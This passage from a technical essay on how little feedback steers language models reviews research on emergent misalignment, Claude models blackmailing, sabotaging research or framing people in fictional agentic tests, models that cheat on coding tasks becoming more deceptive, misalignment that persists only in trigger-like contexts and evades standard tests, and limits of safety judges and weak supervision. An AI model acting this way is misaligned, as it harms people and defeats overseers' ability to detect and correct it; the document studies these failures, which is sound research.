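In a second construction, the writers explain randomly chosen cases, and the data do not show who wrote what. With a slowly growing number of writers, learning is again hard, although a modest number of explanations from any one of them would be enough. Both proofs assume either that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers or that a simple type of pseudorandom generator exists. (The lattice assumption concerns general lattices, so Anthropic's algorithm for structured ones does not refute it.)

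These are worst cases for chains of linear predictors, and parity behaves differently. Joshi and colleagues show that for noisy parities, the steps can reveal the target even if the learner cannot tell which source they came from. Their positive result also suggests a remedy. If the learner can choose which examples to have explained, and a single writer explains each batch, it can combine predictors trained on different batches. The number of explanations it needs from each writer then does not depend on the target accuracy. Developers already do some of this when they filter solutions by style or rewrite them in a uniform format.

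### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

People can also supply steps indirectly, by rating each step a model writes (*process feedback*) instead of only its final answer (*outcome feedback*). In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% compared with outcome feedback.

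Process feedback is expensive, and it may not greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that when the data have good coverage, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than from process feedback, apart from factors polynomial in the number of steps. They conclude that any advantage of process feedback in practice probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms.

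For parity, those limitations are the whole difficulty. Each step has only two possible values, so a rater who marks a step right or wrong reveals its correct value. Process feedback on a model's random attempts is therefore as good as a set of worked solutions. In the eight-bit example, it reduces the number of examples from 72 to 20 and the number of candidates to search from $2.4\times10^{19}$ to 7,972. Random steps are all correct once in 256 attempts on average, so coverage is not the obstacle. A small difference in sample complexity can thus come with an enormous difference in computing time, a possibility the theorem leaves open.

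Jia and colleagues also show how to calculate step rewards from outcomes when the learner can complete a partial response and check the result. The reward for a step is its *advantage*, or how much the step raises the expected final reward. This works well if the model can usually complete a partial response correctly. But if a model writes random parities, its final answer is right half the time whatever the earlier steps were. Every step except the last then has an advantage of zero, and the calculated rewards contain no more information than the outcome did.

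### Who supplies the steps

The lower bound for parity still applies to a learner that sees only the answers. Malach writes that the complexity of learning did not "disappear", because the learner now needs data that show the internal computation, and such data may be hard or impossible to get. Someone who writes out the steps of a parity must already know which features matter, so they could have told the learner those features directly.

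Pretraining is useful because many people have already written such steps for their own reasons, in textbooks, forum answers and solutions to exercises. Developers pay to collect and filter this material, and to train on it long enough for the rare worked solutions to have an effect. Reinforcement learning on answers adds little to the cost if the model has already learned the method.

For an intended goal, the equivalent of a worked solution is an explanation of how a rater reached a verdict. For the approval rule with ten relevant features among 1,000, raters could go through the ten in a fixed order and note the verdict so far after each one. About 20 correct explanations would then be enough to learn the rule, and the search would cover fewer than 10,000 candidates. Raters who judge by feel cannot provide such explanations. If they make up reasons afterwards, a model may learn to imitate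 the reasons without predicting the verdicts any better.

The pretraining data need not discuss the exact goal if a model can transfer reasoning steps from one kind of problem to another, and human writing contains a great deal of reasoning about what people should do. But Tsilivis and colleagues used the same target for pretraining and reinforcement learning in their parity experiments and theorems, and they leave different targets to future work. If the steps do not transfer, and nobody has written out the reasoning for a new kind of case, a learner with outcome feedback still faces the same search it would face without worked steps.

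## Language models steered by a few thousand examples

Since 2023, researchers have measured how little feedback it takes to steer a pretrained model, in examples and in bits. They have also found that equally small amounts of training can change a model's behaviour in ways not shown in the examples.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without using comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from online communities and wrote 200 themselves. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers at least equal to those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases, and at least equal to those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%.

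Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed how to refuse a harmful request. The model still responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to give an unsafe answer when that intent was implicit.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the LIMA examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of one particular task. The task-specific models were far more accurate at their tasks. But on GSM8K math problems, the LIMA model won more head-to-head preference comparisons even though many of its answers were wrong. Preference ratings, which were also the main evidence in the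 LIMA study, can therefore make a model look more capable than it is.

### Measuring the change in bits

An example can be one word or a long essay, so the number of examples is a crude measure of how much a model had to learn. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count bits instead. If $\theta$ stands for a model's weights, the complexity of reaching a score $\delta$ on a task $T$ is

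$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length of }P:\ P\text{ scores at least }\delta\text{ on }T\text{ when given }\theta\}.$$

Like Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is uncomputable, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound. Their programs contain compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of extra weights. Standard software libraries do not count towards the length.

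On GSM8K, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits.

Pretraining makes these scores possible. With random weights, no tested program got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about five million bits. After the developers gave the model its usual further training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little difference, partly because that training included GSM8K's training problems.

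Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further by training only 13 numbers (208 bits) and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers to imitate solutions raised it to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward is a cleaner signal. It carries at most one bit, which concerns only whether the answer was right, whereas imitation also has to fit details of a solution that are irrelevant to success.

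The size of the gain depends on how Morris and colleagues measure it. In another set of their results, the untrained model already scores 88% on GSM8K, and training the 13 numbers adds less than four points. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training them raises the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raises it to 55.2%. An update of 13 numbers can hardly contain new mathematics. Morris and colleagues mention the theory that the model already had the knowledge and training only had to change its style, for example by making its answers longer.

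### Why few labels can be enough

These measurements provide what the prior-weighted sample bound needs, which is an estimate of how much weight a learner could give the right rule in advance. If a change to the model takes $b$ bits to write down, and the learner treats all changes of that length alike, each has a prior weight of $2^{-b}$. The Occam bound for noisy labels then guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the true error is at most 10 percentage points above the error on the training labels once there are

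$$m=50\,(b\ln2+4.6)\ \text{labels}.$$

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply a sharper version of this bound to safety judges, models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. In their smallest design, they train one number for each of a judge's 32 layers and round it to two bits. A scale shared by all layers takes another 16 bits, for a total of 80.

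| Change to the model | Bits | Labels that guarantee a gap of at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest safety-judge update (Lamb and colleagues) | 80 | 3,000 |
| 13 trained numbers (Morris and colleagues) | 208 | 7,400 |
| Short program for Olmo3 32B (Vergara-Browne and colleagues) | 4,358 | 151,000 |
| Three million trained numbers, the smallest standard LoRA update to Llama 3 8B | 48 million | 1.7 billion |

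LoRA, in the last row, is a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added weights. On a dataset of 300,567 labelled responses, Lamb and colleagues could guarantee nothing about the error rates of judges they had adapted with ordinary LoRA. For judges adapted with their compact updates, they could guarantee error rates no higher than 17% to 23%, depending on the model. The compact judges' error rates on the test cases were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than those of the ordinary LoRA judges. Some guarantees were still informative with only 792 labels.

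The same reasoning applies to prompts. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that there are so many possible prompts that a prior that weights them all equally can't give a useful guarantee from a small dataset.

Fine-tuning often works with fewer examples than the bound requires. With 1,000 labels, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 10 points only for changes that can be described in 22 bits or fewer, and nobody has described the LIMA model's change in so few bits. The measured lengths are upper limits, so the true prior weights may be higher. The bound may also be loose.

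GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, just enough for the 13 numbers in the table. But Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If Qwen trained on the GSM8K problems themselves, its prior already depended on the labels, so the guarantee does not apply.

The calculation applies to any short rule, good or bad. Given the same pretrained model, a rule that people would reject can be just as short as the rule they want.

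### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by advocating enslaving humans and giving malicious advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

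In the control conditions, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the effect. It depended on what the answers implied about the kind of assistant that would write them.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated correct and incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct advice did not. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found the same contrast in four smaller open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). After training on harmful advice,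 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on good advice from the same fields, the rate was at most 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. Each reward was a single number and included no description of villains or world domination. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

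They found that representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally with one meaning. The most influential feature responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In their explanation, a model learns many characters in pretraining. Shifting towards a malicious character makes the model more likely to give bad advice, which the training rewards, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

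This shift takes very little information to specify. Vetter and colleagues strengthened one feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B and got misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning had reached at most 35%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the models where they tested them. The autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 features, so identifying one takes 18 bits, plus a few for the strength. Given the model and its autoencoder, the misaligned behavior therefore has a shorter description than any change in the table above.

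The insecure code fits both "write insecure code" and "behave maliciously in general", so the prior determines which rule the model learns. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general one is measurably more stable and efficient. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, by the same authors, explains that models learned to give bad medical advice without wider misalignment only when training included a penalty for changing behaviour in other domains. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict emergent misalignment, so people's intuitions about what such a prior favours are not reliable.

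However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could partly predict its alignment scores afterwards.

The link to pretraining text is less direct than the persona explanation suggests. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers a language model wrote from the same material did. So the format of the examples or their machine-written style seems to matter, as well as their content.

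### How common it is and how well it can be undone

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently more misaligned from the insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment dropped in all four model families it tested, but those models were also all large. Vetter and colleagues trained their small models on harmful advice instead of code, and Wang and colleagues found that bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code.

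Stopping training early often helped prevent misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after eight training steps, or about 1,000 examples, and showed no significant misalignment compared with the version trained on secure code. By the end of training, at about 5,000 examples, it was badly misaligned. Across all the affected runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.

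Reversing the effect can be quick too. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code.

A model can score low for misalignment on a standard test and still be misaligned in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions after training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. But when the prompt included instructions resembling those in the original coding data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. The additional training seems to have taught it to behave well in most contexts, but not in the one where it had learned to behave badly.

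### Which alignment training carried over

Developers want the opposite kind of generalisation, in which a few good examples produce good behaviour everywhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that does this. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that sometimes did serious harm in fictional tests. These tests give the model a goal it could advance by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

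They attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Most of Claude's alignment data was ordinary chats, while the tests asked it to act on its own with software tools. They argue that in such unfamiliar situations, the model falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do, and much of the text about AIs is science fiction. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

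The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour on the three tests after different kinds of training.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
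| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, so the examples look quite unlike the tests. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like scenarios mostly improved the targeted score and did not reduce misalignment on the separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations very different from those scenarios. This kind of training can harm oversight, because it makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect.

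Another approach, by Kutasov and colleagues, was to change the prior by training a model, before the usual fine-tuning, on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

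The explanations helped, plausibly because they rule out more of the competing rules. An example of refusing to blackmail an engineer fits the rule "do not blackmail engineers in stories like this one" just as well as the rule "do not harm people to reach a goal". An answer that explains why the harm would be wrong fits the second rule much better than the first. Similarly, worked steps can reveal a parity that is almost impossible to find from answers alone.

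However, good results like these may be the exception, and much alignment training may change behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants and found that plain examples of good behaviour, the obvious choice, were among the worst. They also found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked about "your" beliefs than when asked about "Claude's" beliefs, so the training had not fully connected the two.

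It is also uncertain how broadly the successful training works. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that Claude would act harmfully in situations their tests miss. In separate work on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic describes its evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment, and it did not test whether the gains persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

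### Learning from a supervisor that makes mistakes

As models become more capable, people will increasingly have to give feedback on work that they cannot fully judge, and some of it will be wrong. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI simulated this with a weak model in the place of the people. They trained the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. They measured it by

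$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 84% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 80% of the gap.

When GPT-4 was the student and its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, ordinary fine-tuning recovered about 25% of the gap on language tasks. This rose to nearly 80% with an extra term in the training objective that let the student keep its own confident answers when it disagreed with the supervisor. Ordinary fine-tuning typically recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task that most resembles learning a goal.

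Description lengths help explain when a student will copy its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 200 of 1,000 examples. If the mistakes have no pattern, a rule that reproduces them has to list them, which takes about 720 bits. The student does no better this way than by using the right rule and treating the mistakes as noise. But suppose all 200 mistakes come from approving wrong answers that sound confident. Adding "or sounds confident" to the rule might take 20 bits, and the longer rule fits every label. A student that weighs simplicity against fit will then copy the mistakes, and more labels of the same kind will only increase the advantage of copying them.

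Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved a related result in 2024. Let $f$ be the right rule, $w$ the supervisor's labels and $s$ the student's rule, with distances measured by average squared difference. If the student picks the best fit to $w$ from a convex set of rules that contains $f$, then

$$\|s-f\|^2\le\|w-f\|^2-\|s-w\|^2.$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. But if the student can reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, the two don't disagree, and the student does no better than the supervisor.

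Large networks can reproduce almost any mistakes in their training labels if they train for long enough, so it matters when training stops. In 2025, Marko Medvedev and colleagues proved that even a simple network with a random first layer can outperform a smaller one that supplies all its labels, if training stops early, and they proved limits on how much it can gain. In the same year, Yijun Dong and colleagues showed in a simplified setting that more labels reduce random errors involving features that only the supervisor uses, but not those involving features that both models use. Consistent with this, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found in tests on language models that student models gained more when they and their supervisors had learned different things. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which is a problem for plans to have AI systems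 supervise one another.

Wrong labels that seem to come from bad intentions can do harm beyond the task they were written for. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect health advice, making 25% of the answers incorrect was enough to make GPT-4o mildly misaligned in general, while code required 75%. They warn that the same could happen by accident if models learn to exploit feedback that people can no longer check. In an early experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive.

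Kutasov and colleagues got mixed results from using models to supervise the training data. When they used an existing model of human preferences to select the test-like examples, the results were even worse than with a simple filter for good behaviour. They think the preference model was a poor judge of these situations. Claude Sonnet 4, however, improved its own training data for the advice experiment by rewriting each answer with the relevant part of the constitution to refer to. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. A model can therefore correct some of its own faults, at least when it has a written standard and is more reliable at revising answers to meet it than at following it in the first place.

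### Cases that nobody can grade

Every experiment in this section measures success on cases that a person or model can grade. Weak-to-strong experiments also need correct answers to calculate how much of the performance gap the student recovered. People who supervise a system on questions they cannot answer have no such measure, so they cannot tell whether it has corrected their mistakes or copied them.

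Testing a model on more questions of the same kind does not show how it will answer other kinds. If it gives no misaligned answers in 240 independent tries, its true rate on such questions could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A hundred times as many tries, still with no misaligned answers, would lower that limit to about 0.01%, but only for questions of that kind.

Looking inside the model can provide some more evidence. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the feature for toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But they knew what to look for because they had already produced and graded the misbehaviour.

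The guarantees for safety judges have the same limit. Lamb and colleagues assume that the labels are correct, and their bounds apply only while the monitored model, its instructions and the mix of prompts stay the same. If some responses fooled the labelers, a judge that works like the human simulator would get at least as good a guarantee as one that reports the truth.
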